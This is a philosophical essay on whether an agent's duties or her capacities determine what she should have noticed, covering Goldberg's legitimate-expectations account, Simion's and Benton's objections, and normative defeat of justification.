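# Whether duties or capacities fix what an agent must notice

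## What it means to say that someone should have noticed

After something has gone wrong, people often say that a doctor should have noticed a symptom, or that an accountant should have noticed a figure that did not add up. Philosophers discuss such claims mainly in epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief) and in the theory of moral responsibility. They disagree about what makes the claims true. Some hold that a person should have noticed a fact because she owed it to somebody to notice, for example because it was part of her job or because she had promised. Others hold that she should have noticed it because she could easily have done so using her senses and reasoning, regardless of what she owed to anyone.

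### Four people on a beach

A swimmer sixty metres out gets into difficulty, and four people on the beach fail to notice.

The *inattentive lifeguard* is on duty. She has good eyesight, she is facing the water, and the swimmer is in plain view, but her mind is on a quarrel she had that morning.

The *lifeguard with failed sight* sits in the next chair and scans the water just as her instructors taught her. She has lost her distance vision to an eye disease, so gradually that she doesn't know it. She does not notice the swimmer because she cannot see him.

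The *sharp-eyed sunbather* lies on a towel facing the sea. He has excellent eyesight and the same view as the lifeguards. He does not work at the beach, nobody has asked him to watch anyone, and he is thinking about lunch.

The *sunbather behind the dune* has no duty to watch either, and a bank of sand stands between him and the water.

Suppose first that duties alone decide what a person should notice, and then that abilities alone decide it.

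| | Duty to watch? | Able to see the swimmer? | If duties decide | If abilities decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive lifeguard | Yes | Yes | Should have noticed | Should have noticed |
| Lifeguard with failed sight | Yes | No | Should have noticed | No requirement |
| Sharp-eyed sunbather | No | Yes | No requirement | Should have noticed |
| Sunbather behind the dune | No | No | No requirement | No requirement |

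Everyone can agree about the inattentive lifeguard and the man behind the dune. The other two cases seem to divide the views, though less clearly than the table suggests. Whether the lifeguard whose sight failed was "able" to see the swimmer depends on whose abilities count. Mona Simion's *Resistance to Evidence and the Duty to Believe* (2023) defends a capacity-based account on which the standard is what people of one's type can easily take in. A normal adult in that chair would have seen the swimmer, so by that standard the lifeguard should have noticed, and the disagreement disappears. It also disappears, with the opposite verdict, if her duty lapsed when her sight failed, as it would under the principle that "ought" implies "can" (nobody has to do what they are unable to do).

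The case of the sharp-eyed sunbather is no more straightforward. Perhaps everyone owes strangers a little attention, enough that anybody ought to notice a man shouting for help ten metres away. If so, the sunbather also has a duty, though a less demanding one than a lifeguard's, and whether it extends to someone sixty metres out is a detail. The cases therefore test the views only once each side has defined what it means by a duty or an ability.

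### Noticing, and what there is to notice

To *notice* a fact is to take it in through perception, memory or inference, so that it can affect what one believes and does. Seeing is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Light from the struggling swimmer reached the inattentive lifeguard's eyes but made no difference to what she believed or did. A colleague who infers from an abandoned towel that a swimmer has been gone too long has noticed that he is missing without seeing him.

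An agent's *required awareness* is the set of facts that she ought to notice in a given situation. A lifeguard's presumably includes the fact that a swimmer is in trouble, but not the colour of his trunks. The dispute is about whether an agent's duties or her capacities determine which facts belong to this set.

*Available evidence* consists of the facts within easy reach of a person's perception and reasoning, whether or not she takes them up. In Simion's example, a person who pays no attention to the table in front of her still has evidence that it is there, but she has no evidence of a new table that someone has put in the next room without telling her. Simion recognises several limits on what is within reach. The first is what kinds of thing a creature can process. A car in the driveway is evidence for an adult that its owner is at home, but not for Simion's three-year-old son, who cannot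 yet make the connection. The second is quantity, since a person may be able to take up any one of a hundred facts in her visual field but not all of them. The surroundings also matter. Simion writes that we are supposed to read the newspaper on the table but not the letter under the doormat, because we cannot read everything and written testimony is more likely to turn up in the newspaper.

A person is *in a position to know* a fact when she only has to take it up and process it to know it. If she would first have to open her eyes, turn round, walk into another room or telephone somebody, on Simion's usage she is merely in a position to *come to* know it. Sanford Goldberg (2017) draws the line differently. In *Should have known*, he argues that a person sometimes should have known something that she was in no position to know *given her evidence at the time*. How far he and Simion disagree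 therefore depends partly on how much one counts as a person's evidence.

### Responding to evidence and going to look for it

The inattentive lifeguard was facing the water. If she had been sitting with her back to it, chatting to a friend, she would not have been in a position to know about the swimmer, because she would have had to turn round first, but nobody would think better of her for that. Much of a lifeguard's work is looking where trouble might be, so a theory that covered only how she responds to what she can already see would leave out most of what she is there to do.

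The two failures are nonetheless different. In her book chapter *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* (2024), Simion compares two detectives at a crime scene. Greg is lazy. He glances round, finds nothing, and concludes that there is no evidence against the butler. Dave is thorough and finds conclusive evidence, but he is a close friend of the butler and does not form the belief that the butler did it. Both are bad detectives who fall short of what their job expects of them, but only Dave has the evidence and resists it. Simion explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of "should". One governs how a person responds at a given moment to the evidence available to her, and the other governs how responsibly she conducts an inquiry over time. In her paper on the duty to believe, Simion deals with the first kind and stays neutral on whether being in a position to *come to* know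 something also creates requirements, which leaves open the case of the lifeguard with her back to the sea.

Looking well can require a person to ignore available evidence. Jane Friedman describes spending an hour at the Chrysler Building on a counting task. To get the count right, she has to stay focused on it, draw only the inferences that bear on it and do her best to ignore everything else around her, and this seems to be what she should do. If she were on a beach instead, counting the children of a school party as they came out of the water, she might miss a man in difficulty further out because she was counting carefully. Any account of required awareness has to allow for this, because if she ought to take up every available fact, doing one thing properly would always mean failing at many others.

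### Requirement, blame and justification

"You should have noticed" is usually a reproach that conflates three questions. Did the person have to notice the fact? Is she to blame for not noticing it? Were the beliefs she held in the meantime justified?

The lifeguard with failed sight illustrates the difference between being required to notice something and being to blame for missing it. One may well think that she should have noticed the swimmer, given her job, and still not blame her at all. If she also threw away two reminders for an eye test, she begins to look blameworthy, but what she had to notice from her chair is the same. Goldberg says explicitly that his subject is the requirement. On his account, that someone should have known something does not entail that her ignorance of it was culpable.

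The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* surveys a separate literature on blame. On the strictest position, a person is blameworthy only if she acted, then or earlier, in the conscious belief that she was doing wrong. A pilot might begin her take-off unaware that the gust lock, which holds a parked aircraft's control surfaces still, is engaged. On the strict position she is blameworthy only if she is blameworthy for not knowing about the lock, and she is blameworthy for that only if her ignorance can be traced to some occasion on which she knowingly did wrong. Other philosophers require only that she had the capacity to be aware of what mattered. Recent writers in this debate tend to count any true belief as awareness, which is a weaker notion than noticing. A lifeguard who believes on a superstitious hunch that somebody is drowning, and happens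 to be right, is aware of it in this sense but has not noticed it.

The inattentive lifeguard presumably believed all along that everyone in the water was safe, which raises the question of whether her belief was justified. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defend *evidentialism*, the view that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence. They would judge her belief by the evidence she had, "however one came to possess that evidence" (1985, quoted in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*), and they accept that irresponsible conduct can lead to justified beliefs. Some of their critics reply that evidence a person should have had can undermine the justification for her belief, even if she never gets that evidence.

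One can agree with Conee and Feldman about justification and still condemn the lifeguard. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* keeps their account of justified belief and adds a separate duty to acquire evidence. Matthew McGrath, in *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, also defends evidentialism while denying that epistemic justification and epistemic obligation are equivalent. Stapleford (2012), in *Epistemic Duties and Failure to Understand One's Evidence*, reports that Conee and Feldman themselves draw a related distinction between evaluating a belief and evaluating the person who holds it. Someone in a lighted room who finds herself believing that the lights are on has a justified belief, even if she had no control over forming it and so deserves no credit.

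Duties and capacities are competing answers to the question of what an agent is required to notice. Evidence about the other two questions may not settle this one. For instance, someone might argue that because nobody would blame the lifeguard whose sight had failed, there was nothing she should have noticed. That argument assumes that people are to blame whenever they fail to notice what they should, which is doubtful.

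### Three views and what would tell between them

On the *duty-based view*, an agent's duties to others determine what she must notice. These duties may come from a role, a promise, a task or morality. On the *capacity-based view*, what she must notice is determined by what she, or an agent of her kind, is able to notice. On the *combined view*, duties determine which facts matter, and capacities limit how many of those facts she can be required to notice.

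Goldberg, the leading defender of the duty-based view, bases it on *legitimate expectations*, which are demands that others are entitled to make of a person, not predictions of what she will do. Two people with the same abilities and the same opportunity, only one of whom should have noticed, would support the view. The inattentive lifeguard and the sharp-eyed sunbather seem to be such a pair, at least to anyone who thinks the sunbather did nothing wrong. A clear failure to notice that let nobody down would count against the view. In Simion's example, Alice looks straight at a table in front of her and does not form the belief that there is a table there. Simion thinks that something has gone wrong with Alice as a believer, but that nothing about the case is ethically problematic. A defender of duties has to either find somebody whose legitimate expectation Alice has disappointed or insist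 that she is odd but has broken no requirement.

Alice's case supports the capacity-based view. A case in which inability removed the requirement to notice, rather than just excusing the failure, would also support it. Such cases are hard to find, because the intuition that someone is not to blame is easily mistaken for the intuition that there was nothing she had to notice. The view is in trouble if a requirement can remain when a person has lost every relevant ability. It also has trouble with the many facts a person is able to notice but seems to have no duty to. The sharp-eyed sunbather could have noticed how many gulls were on the breakwater and how many stripes were on the nearest umbrella, but it is hard to believe that he ought to have noticed either.

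The combined view fits best if changing only the duty changes the verdict, and changing only the capacity does too. Two cases could count against it. If Alice should have noticed something she missed, then an agent can be required to notice something that no duty selects. If the lifeguard whose sight has failed should have noticed the swimmer, then either capacities do not limit what an agent must notice, or the capacities that set the limit are not her own.

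### Why epistemologists kept to the evidence a person has

For a long time epistemologists said little about this. Matthew Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, observes that they focus mainly on cases involving evidence a person possesses. Carolina Flores, in her review *Resistance to Evidence, by Mona Simion*, says the orthodox view, though no longer uncontested, is that epistemic norms cover only the evidence an agent has. Feldman's account of that evidence was very narrow. According to Stapleford, he held that a person's evidence at any time includes only the propositions she is thinking of at that time. On this account, the inattentive lifeguard's evidence does not include the swimmer, and her belief that all is well may fit her evidence perfectly.

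One reason for the restriction was that looking for evidence is an action, and whether to take it depends on what else a person could be doing and what they care about. Feldman concluded, in a passage that Simion quotes, that such questions are "prudential or moral matters, not strictly epistemic matters". On this view, the lifeguard who never looked has a moral failing rather than an epistemic one.

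They also worried more about people believing too much than too little. W. K. Clifford, the Victorian writer on the ethics of belief, held that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence. In *Resistance to Evidence* (2024), Simion presents her project as the counterpart to his, asking whether it is also wrong *not* to believe when the evidence is sufficient. According to her *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, the older emphasis rested on an assumption that suspending judgement is safe, since someone who forms no belief about the swimmer has at least not formed a false or hasty one.

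That assumption is hard to keep when doubt about vaccines and the climate is widespread, since doubters often suspend judgement despite plentiful evidence. Flores and Woodard (2023) go further in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, arguing that epistemic norms apply to when and how we gather evidence. Feldman's point may still be right about lifeguards, whose reasons for watching the water seem to be moral. But even if the requirement is moral, that does not settle whether it extends to a swimmer whom a particular lifeguard could not see.

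## The view that duties set what must be noticed

A patient who learns that her doctor knows nothing about a common illness feels entitled to complain. Goldberg builds the duty-based view on entitlements like hers.

### The three conditions

In *Should have known*, Goldberg argues that a person, S, should have known a fact, p, when

1. somebody else has, or would have, a legitimate expectation about S's epistemic condition (roughly, what she knows, what evidence she has and what inquiries she has made);
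2. S would have to know p in order to meet that expectation; and
3. S does not know p.

The first two conditions make it true that S *should know* p. Adding the third makes it true that she should *have known* it.

The words "would have" allow for expectations that nobody holds. A swimmer who never thinks about the lifeguard would still be entitled to expect her to watch him if he did think about her. The person with the expectation also doesn't need to have p in mind. A patient who has never heard of a particular bacterium can still expect her doctor to have kept up with medicine, and if keeping up would have taught him about the bacterium, the second condition holds.

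Goldberg thinks it is uncontroversial that a person should have known something when all three conditions hold. His controversial claim is that they sometimes hold even when the person's evidence at the time left her in no position to know it. The inattentive lifeguard is a poor test of this claim because the swimmer was in plain view, so one could say the lifeguard had the evidence all along. A better test is the case of Minh, a lawyer, in Goldberg's *Normative expectations in epistemology* (2021). Jonathan Matheson retells the case in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*. Minh spent most of last year studying the part of the law that bears on a lawsuit. He knows that this area of law seldom changes, and a colleague he trusts has assured him that nothing relevant has changed since. The colleague is wrong. All of Minh's evidence supports his belief that the law is the same, and thinking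 harder would not have helped him. But he was supposed to check, and if he had, he would have known that the law had changed.

Matheson, an evidentialist, rejects much of what Goldberg says about justification but agrees that Minh has violated a legitimate expectation. Some of Goldberg's other critics, including Matthew McGrath, seem to have taken a similar view in conversation with him, accepting that such cases exist and doubting only that they matter to epistemology proper. Their dispute with Goldberg is about which branch of philosophy should deal with Minh's case, and both sides can agree that he should have known.

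### Roles, and what anyone may expect of anyone

Goldberg names two main sources of legitimate expectations. One is participation in a social practice, where a person's role gives others "practice-generated entitlements" to expect things of her. Goldberg (2018), in *What we owe each other, epistemologically speaking*, lists many of these. The law enforces some of them. A court can find a doctor negligent if he harms a patient because he didn't know how to treat a familiar condition, and a lawyer who doesn't know the relevant law can be disbarred. Professional bodies write others down. Many are unwritten, such as what business partners come to expect of each other over the years. In one of Goldberg's cases, a married couple, Jackie and Jill, keep a shopping list on the fridge, and each expects the other to read it before going to the shops. When Jackie goes without looking and comes home with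 no milk, Jill can say that Jackie should have known they needed it.

The other source is morality and epistemic assessment in general. For example, people can expect one another to recognise when somebody's feelings are hurt, whatever their jobs. Goldberg considered whether these expectations also come from a practice in which everybody takes part, but colleagues who work on ethics doubted it, and he left the matter open. The sharp-eyed sunbather has no role on the beach, so a defender of the duty view who thinks he should have noticed the swimmer would have to appeal to this second source.

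In both cases the expectation has to be normative, a demand rather than a prediction. Goldberg distinguishes the two by what happens when the expectation is disappointed. If a patient had merely predicted that her doctor knew the best treatment for a common complaint, she ought to drop the prediction on learning that he didn't. Instead, she keeps the expectation and criticises the doctor for not meeting it. Regularities within a practice aren't enough to justify a normative expectation. Most footballers run fast, but the rules don't require them to, so the rules don't entitle anyone to expect it of them.

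On this view, what people must notice varies from one community to another, even if everyone has the same abilities. Goldberg imagines a technocratic society, in which laypeople owe it to one another to follow expert opinion when they have access to it, and a libertarian one, in which nobody may rely on anyone whose reliability they have not checked for themselves. He admits that both are cartoonish. Someone who has a newspaper reporting what the experts announced, but has not taken it in, has let others down in the technocratic society but may have let nobody down in the libertarian one. Whether this result is welcome depends on how much one thinks local custom should matter, which is the subject of much of the criticism of Goldberg.

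### The doctor who missed the research

The standard example is a doctor who believes that stress causes stomach ulcers. He has not read the widely available research showing that the major cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Suppose that nothing in his practice suggests that he is wrong. His old textbooks mention stress, and his ulcer patients tend to say they are under a lot of it.

The doctor meets all three conditions. His patients are entitled to expect him to keep up with research on common illnesses. A doctor who had kept up would know about the bacteria, but he doesn't. On Goldberg's account, he should have known, even though he could not have worked it out from the evidence he had.

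*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) examines the usual story of how researchers came to abandon the bacterial hypothesis too early, in the middle of the twentieth century. On that story, the main reason was a large study by Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, which suggested that the human stomach contained no bacteria. Patients then could expect their doctor to keep up with the journals, just as patients can now, but a doctor who did so conscientiously after Palmer's study would have come no nearer to the truth about ulcers, so the second condition fails. This verdict seems right, but it doesn't particularly favour duties, because a defender of capacities would reach it too, on the ground that the evidence was not available to the doctor.

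A present-day chemist who develops paints could follow the medical journals as easily as the doctor, and he too believes that stress causes ulcers. He is mistaken, but it would be odd to tell him that he should have known better. The duty-based view needs pairs like this, in which both men have much the same abilities and access to the journals, and the difference seems to be that people rely only on the doctor for medical advice.

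The doctor's case shows that a person can be required to know more than his present evidence supports. It does not show that a requirement can survive the loss of an ability, because the doctor could have read the journals. Goldberg considers the objection that his account breaks the principle that "ought" implies "can". He replies that the "should" in "should have known" often reflects what others rightly expect, and that he sees no reason to impose the principle on expectations. If one did impose it, he says, there would be no epistemically interesting cases of people who should have known, and there clearly are some. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Minh and the doctor could both have found out by taking some ordinary step beforehand. Someone who accepts the principle can therefore accept both cases, provided that "can" covers what a person could have done earlier.

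Goldberg does give abilities some role. One of his examples of an illegitimate expectation is an imperious boss's demand for more work than any ordinary human could do. The demand is illegitimate partly because nobody could meet it. The lifeguard whose sight has failed is different, because an ordinary human could do what her job requires. It looks as though Goldberg can say both that she should have noticed the swimmer and that the boss's workers have not fallen short, but only because he takes the abilities of ordinary people into account when deciding which expectations are legitimate.

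### Why anyone is entitled to expect anything

In his 2018 book, *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, Goldberg argues that epistemic norms exist because people are entitled to expect certain things of one another. Simion raises the worry that the explanation runs the other way, and that we are entitled to expect doctors to keep up with research because a norm already says they should. Expectations would then only reflect the norms, and anyone who wanted to know what a person must notice would have to study the norms themselves. Simion sets this worry aside because Goldberg reverses that order of explanation. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares the issue to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

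He therefore has to explain the entitlement without mentioning any norm of belief. His argument, part of which Benton quotes, runs roughly as follows:

1. It is practically rational for people to share information and to act together.
2. It would not be rational unless they were entitled to expect one another to form beliefs in reliable ways and to keep those beliefs coherent.
3. So they are entitled to expect this.

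Simion illustrates the second premise with two people moving a sofa. If you couldn't expect me to have reliable and consistent beliefs about where the sofa is, it would make no sense for you to pick up the other end. The first premise rests on our being a social species, since people who opted out of sharing information would lack nearly everything they now know.

This gives Goldberg a set of basic expectations that apply to everybody. A belief is provisionally proper if it comes from a reliable process that the person is permitted to rely on, and if she has checked it at least minimally for coherence with her other beliefs. More general expectations, including those that come with roles, can then disqualify it. He compares this to a job interview, where a candidate who meets every advertised criterion may still lose the job by turning up in flip-flops. The doctor may have formed his belief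 about ulcers from teachers and textbooks that were usually right, but he has fallen short of what people expect of doctors.

A role generates legitimate expectations only if the practice it belongs to is legitimate. According to the Notre Dame reviewer, the book counts a practice as legitimate if it is ongoing or recognised, its standards are widely acknowledged and tend to make people's beliefs more reliable, and nobody has seriously challenged it. The reviewer objects that Goldberg promised to explain why people ought to form beliefs reliably without assuming that reliable belief is good, but the reliability requirement assumes it. The basic expectations raise the same problem, because they assume that we want truths and want to avoid falsehoods.

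I think the objection succeeds against Goldberg's more ambitious claim, but the duty-based view of noticing can survive it.

Someone can hold that the value of truth comes first and also that duties determine which truths a particular person must notice.

The same reviewer's other objection is harder to answer. It concerns a man riding home on a bus after the end of the world who decides, for no reason, to count the motes of dust on the next seat, and does it sloppily. Nobody will rely on his answer. Goldberg allows that a solitary person can have expectations of himself. That explains the norm for a man counting his blood pressure pills, who will later need to remember how many he took, but not for the man counting dust, whose future self won't care. Either the careless count breaches no norm, which the reviewer finds tempting to say, or some norms do not come from expectations.

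### A society that does not listen

Simion calls her main objection the scope problem. If epistemic norms come from practices of sharing information and acting together, they apply only where those practices exist. She imagines a society whose members share information about most things but have no practice of doing so about sexual assault, so nobody there is entitled to expect anyone to be sensitive to what victims say. It seems to follow that people in this society are permitted to ignore a victim's testimony and keep believing the man she accuses is innocent. Simion thinks this is clearly wrong, since a society cannot make testimony weaker evidence just by becoming more sexist.

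In a second version, the society does have a practice, but a bad one in which people actively distrust victims. This practice seems to create an expectation that one should *not* believe them.

Simion considers two replies on Goldberg's behalf. The first is that sharing information about some topics may entitle people to expect reliability about all of them. She answers that such expectations depend on where one is. It is reasonable to expect people in Eastern Europe to know a lot about the region's history, but less reasonable to expect this of people in Canada. The second is that the demand for reliability may help, since victims' testimony is highly reliable. She answers that reliability alone doesn't create an expectation on Goldberg's view, because cooperation must also give people a reason for the practice. She adds that failing to believe truths is not unreliable in the way that believing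 falsehoods is. She also suggests that it might even be rational to keep up the bad practice. Women who broke with it might face severe punishment or, in her most extreme version, a demon might wipe out humanity if people began to believe victims.

Goldberg has a better answer to the bad practice than either of these. *What we owe each other* says that legitimacy has legal, moral and possibly further social constraints. If a practice is unjust or unethical, the expectations that come with it are illegitimate, and nobody can use them to criticise what another person believes. Goldberg applies this to expectations that reflect racial or gender prejudice, which he says the epistemologist is free to reject. So even though Simion's demon makes the practice rational to continue, the practice can still be unjust and its expectations illegitimate. The demand for reliability may also rule out more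 than Simion allows, because the members of her society not only fail to believe victims but often falsely believe that guilty men are innocent.

This answer relies on the moral constraints in the 2018 article. The three conditions that the Notre Dame reviewer finds in the book are a weaker safeguard. A sexist custom can be long established and widely acknowledged, and it may have gone unchallenged because people were afraid to challenge it. The reviewer reports that Goldberg thinks legitimacy in this sense ensures that a practice is neither immoral nor unfair, but it is hard to see how the three conditions could ensure that.

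The society with *no* practice is a harder case, because ruling out illegitimate expectations cannot supply a missing one. Here Goldberg needs his second source. He agrees with Miranda Fricker, who introduced the idea of epistemic injustice, that a hearer harms a speaker by giving her less credence out of prejudice. He also agrees with others who hold that hearers owe speakers a certain respect as people who may know things. If that is a moral duty, a woman who reports an assault is entitled to a fair hearing whatever the local custom. Simion notes that Goldberg hinted at a moral source for some of these cases in 2022. *Boult on normative expectations and testimonial injustice* (2025), which discusses a related view held by Cameron Boult, asks whether appealing to deficient expectations gives a properly *epistemic* account of when we owe it to a speaker to accept her word. The same question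 arises for Goldberg, though it matters less if we only want to know what the hearer was required to take in.

Simion has two arguments against relying on morality. The first is that people who are blamelessly ignorant that they are doing wrong are not morally to blame, so moral blame for ignoring a victim presupposes some epistemic fault. Goldberg can largely grant this, because his account concerns what a person should have known, not blame. The second argument uses an example in which Mary's husband Dan spends more and more evenings at the office, comes home smelling of floral perfume and keeps having coffee in town with a colleague called Alice. Mary is pleased that his career is going well and that he is making friends, and she never wonders whether he is having an affair. Many philosophers think we owe extra trust to those close to us, so Mary may be doing rather well morally, yet she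 is missing something she ought to see.

A defender of duties might reply by pointing to the words "or would have" in Goldberg's first condition. If a friend asked Mary whether Dan was faithful, the friend would be entitled to an answer that took account of the perfume. However, we can imagine questions about almost anything. Someone might ask the sunbather how many gulls were on the breakwater, and we don't want to say that he should have known. Presumably the difference is that no one would be entitled to expect an answer about the gulls. But when no role or promise is involved, it is hard to explain this difference without mentioning how obvious the signs were to Mary, which is the sort of fact the capacity-based view relies on.

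### The two detectives again

Simion's second objection, the strength problem, returns to the detectives Greg and Dave. If each has only disappointed a social expectation, the account does not distinguish failing to look from resisting what one has found. She calls this a problem of strength because social expectations are too weak to separate the two demands.

Goldberg could reply that people expect a detective both to search thoroughly and to draw the right conclusion from what he finds. Greg fails to do the first and Dave the second. Because these are different expectations, Goldberg can tell the failures apart. Simion could fairly answer that this only lists the two demands and doesn't explain why they are different in kind. But not everyone would agree that the difference is as deep as she thinks. If norms on gathering evidence are themselves epistemic, as Flores and Woodard argue in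 *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, it is not a mistake to treat Greg's laziness as an epistemic failure alongside Dave's.

The objection is a limited problem for Goldberg's account of what each man should have noticed. Greg should have noticed the evidence, whereas Dave noticed it but failed to take in the conclusion it supported, and Goldberg can accept both claims. The strength problem is more serious for a theory of justified belief, which has to explain what is distinctively wrong with Dave's state of mind.

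### Benton's three difficulties

Benton accepts that expectations matter but doubts that they correctly determine what people should have known. His first objection concerns knowledge inferred from a falsehood. A teacher slightly miscounts her class and concludes that she has enough handouts, having made plenty. An employee who doesn't want to go to work falsely tells her employer that she is sick, and the employer believes her and concludes that she won't be in that day. Both conclusions are true, and many philosophers think that the teacher and the employer know them. Yet we normally expect people to know the premises from which they reason. According to Benton, Goldberg would have to say that failing to know the premise makes the conclusion less justified, which seems wrong.

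This depends on how failing to meet an expectation affects other beliefs. Matheson quotes a definition of normative defeat (the loss of justification through evidence one should have had) from Goldberg's 2021 paper. On that definition, a belief loses its justification only if adding the missing evidence would have made it unjustified. A correct count would have left the teacher just as justified in thinking that she had enough handouts, so that belief stays justified even if she should have known how many pupils were in the room.

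Benton's second difficulty is that we sometimes say "you should have known" where there was nothing to know. Many philosophers hold that we must not assert what we don't know. If a speaker asserts something false, we can reproach her by saying she should have known, since she chose to assert it. But nobody can know a falsehood, and there may have been no better evidence for her to find. One of Benton's examples is Rose, a double agent. Each agency she works for expects her to have certain evidence, but she knows the evidence is false because she invented some of it.

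As they stand, Goldberg's three conditions do seem to allow this, since a person can reasonably expect a speaker to know something that turns out to be untrue. The simplest repair is to add that p must be a fact. This also answers the case of Rose, at least as far as noticing is concerned, because there is no fact she is unaware of. (Benton himself makes the objection conditional on whether Goldberg allows evidence to be false.) The reproach to the speaker then needs another explanation. Goldberg can give one, because he says in his 2018 article that a speaker ought not to assert something unless she has the authority that others can reasonably expect of her. Strictly, she should have either known the claim to be true or not made it, and when the claim was false, she could meet that demand only by keeping quiet.

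The third difficulty is the case of Professor X, who has always returned her referee reports within a week and agrees to review a paper only when she can do so. Everyone who knows this expects her next report within a week, but it is late. She has missed her own aim but broken no rule, and there is nothing she "should have done" in the sense that Goldberg needs.

Goldberg's distinction between normative and predictive expectations accounts for the case of Professor X. An editor who knows her habits has made a prediction that failed, and has no ground for complaint. Benton anticipates this answer and asks what makes an expectation normative. People who take part in a practice can share aims, and in that sense have standards, without any rule that they must achieve those aims. Jackie and Jill's list on the fridge, for example, presumably began as a convenience, but at some point Jackie became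 obliged to read it. Goldberg says that families come to expect things of one another partly through practices that become "mutually acknowledged", and perhaps that is the difference. If Professor X had let the editor plan an issue around her one-week habit, and both of them knew it, a late report would begin to look like a failure. How much acknowledgement this takes is unclear. Goldberg also admits that predictions can influence what we demand, as when people lower their standards for a group because of how they think its members usually behave.

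### Goldberg's work since 2024

Goldberg does not seem to have published a direct reply to either critic. His *Curriculum Vitae*, which has entries running into 2025, lists no article from 2015 onwards whose title indicates a reply, though it does list a forthcoming paper on normative expectations in social epistemology. Readers who want his answers have to piece them together from work he wrote for other purposes.

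Goldberg's two relevant papers from 2024 argue against other people's views. In *Epistemic negligence* (2024), he criticizes Ernest Sosa, who assesses beliefs as performances that can succeed or fail. Goldberg grants that Sosa goes beyond standard evidentialism, which denies that some kinds of negligence matter epistemically, but argues that Sosa still cannot adequately account for negligence. If he is right, this removes one rival explanation of what is wrong with people like Minh, but it doesn't show that expectations explain it better than capacities do.

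The other paper, *Unpossessed evidence revisited* (2024), returns to influential thought experiments by Gilbert Harman in which evidence a person lacks seems to stop her from knowing something. Harman would have said that she loses knowledge but keeps her justification. Goldberg argues that this position is not viable. Either the missing evidence has no bearing on her knowledge, which leaves unexplained why so many readers feel that she doesn't know, or it undermines her knowledge by defeating her justification. The second option gives social expectations a role in assessing knowledge and justification, and Goldberg calls it a minority view. Anyone who accepts it still needs an account of which missing evidence counts, and that was the point in dispute in Simion's society with no practice of listening to victims.

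## Whether failing to notice weakens the beliefs one already holds

Minh should have checked whether the law had changed. It doesn't follow that he was unjustified in believing that it hadn't, since all his evidence supported that belief. If the belief was fully justified, his duty to check may have been only professional or moral, with no more bearing on the theory of knowledge than his duty to return clients' calls. Goldberg thinks the duty to check has more bearing than that, because what a person owes to others can affect how justified her beliefs are, even while she is unaware of what she has missed.

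### Beliefs a person ought to have

Epistemologists call whatever takes away a belief's justification a *defeater*. It is usually something else the person believes. Suppose a colleague told you this morning that she would be in the office all day, but someone reliable tells you he has just seen her board a bus. If you believe him, you are no longer justified in thinking she is in the office.

A *normative defeater* is something a person ought to believe or doubt, whether or not she does. Madison's *On Social Defeat* quotes a widely used definition from Jennifer Lackey's 2008 book on testimony. On this definition, the belief or doubt she ought to have must indicate that a belief she already holds is "either false or unreliably formed or sustained". Suppose you dislike the man who saw the bus and so refuse to believe him. You still ought to believe him, so on Lackey's definition your belief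 about your colleague has lost its justification.

The definition covers people who ignore evidence they have as well as people who never got it. Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, adapts a case of Lackey's in which an optometrist tells a woman that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. She rejects this for no good reason, walks out and sees a car accident. Lackey thinks the defeater is the belief the woman should have formed about her eyesight, whereas Graf thinks it is the optometrist's testimony. Either way, an evidentialist can agree that the woman's belief that there was an accident is unjustified, because the testimony she heard is part of her evidence. Minh's case is more controversial because he had no evidence that the law had changed.

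### The ceiling principle

In *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016), Goldberg proposes a limit on how justified a belief like Minh's can be. It can be no more justified than

1. it is on the evidence the person has, and
2. it would be if she had all the evidence she should have had and responded to it rationally.

Benton restates the principle in terms of probability. If E is the evidence a person has and M is the missing evidence she should have had, the justification for her belief in p can be no higher than the lower of Pr(p | E) and Pr(p | E and M).

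Suppose, in a variant of Minh's case, that he was supposed to read a professional bulletin and didn't. The figures below are invented.

| What the unread bulletin reports | Probability that the law is unchanged, on Minh's evidence | Probability with the bulletin added | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent ruling has probably changed the law | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A proposal to change the law has failed | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.9 |

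Missing evidence can therefore lower the limit on how justified a belief can be, but never raise it. Matheson objects to this asymmetry because he sees no reason why a person must have evidence for it to support a belief but not for it to undermine one. Goldberg might answer that Minh can't take credit for work he didn't do. That seems fair if justification is partly a matter of credit, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks justification depends only on how well a belief fits the evidence.

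In the first row the ceiling is 0.4 even though a trusted colleague has assured Minh that nothing has changed. Goldberg calls this *Epistemic Strict Liability*. On this view, a person is answerable to the evidence she should have had, whatever reasons she had to think it would make no difference.

Graf thinks that this gets some cases wrong, and that what matters is whether the believer was responsible. In one of Graf's examples, Sarah relies on an unreliable tabloid without checking its quality, but the columnist she happens to read is exceptionally reliable. If she had all the evidence about the tabloid and the columnist, her belief would be as well supported as before, so the ceiling principle finds nothing wrong with it. Graf thinks it is defective because she was merely lucky. Michael, by contrast, believes that the tip of the tongue is mainly responsible for tasting sweetness. He learned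 this at school and has just confirmed it in his old biology book, but a quick search online would have shown him that it is a myth. Graf thinks that his belief is still justified. (Goldberg could agree, as long as nobody was entitled to expect Michael to search.)

Graf proposes that a belief is undefeated when the believer bases it on evidence that the *total* relevant evidence, including the part she lacks, supports it. Sarah fails this test. Michael passes it, but Minh seems to pass it too, because his colleague's assurance and the stability of this area of law are evidence that the total evidence supports his belief. Anyone who is sure that Minh's belief was unjustified will find Graf's test too lenient.

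### Benton's objections

Suppose the bulletin with the bad news comes out on Tuesday, when Minh should read it, but he doesn't read it until Friday. According to the ceiling principle, his justification falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on Tuesday, when nothing has changed as far as he can tell. When he learns the bad news on Friday, his justification doesn't fall, because it has already fallen. Benton finds this strange, because surely a person's justification should go down when she *gets* the evidence against her belief.

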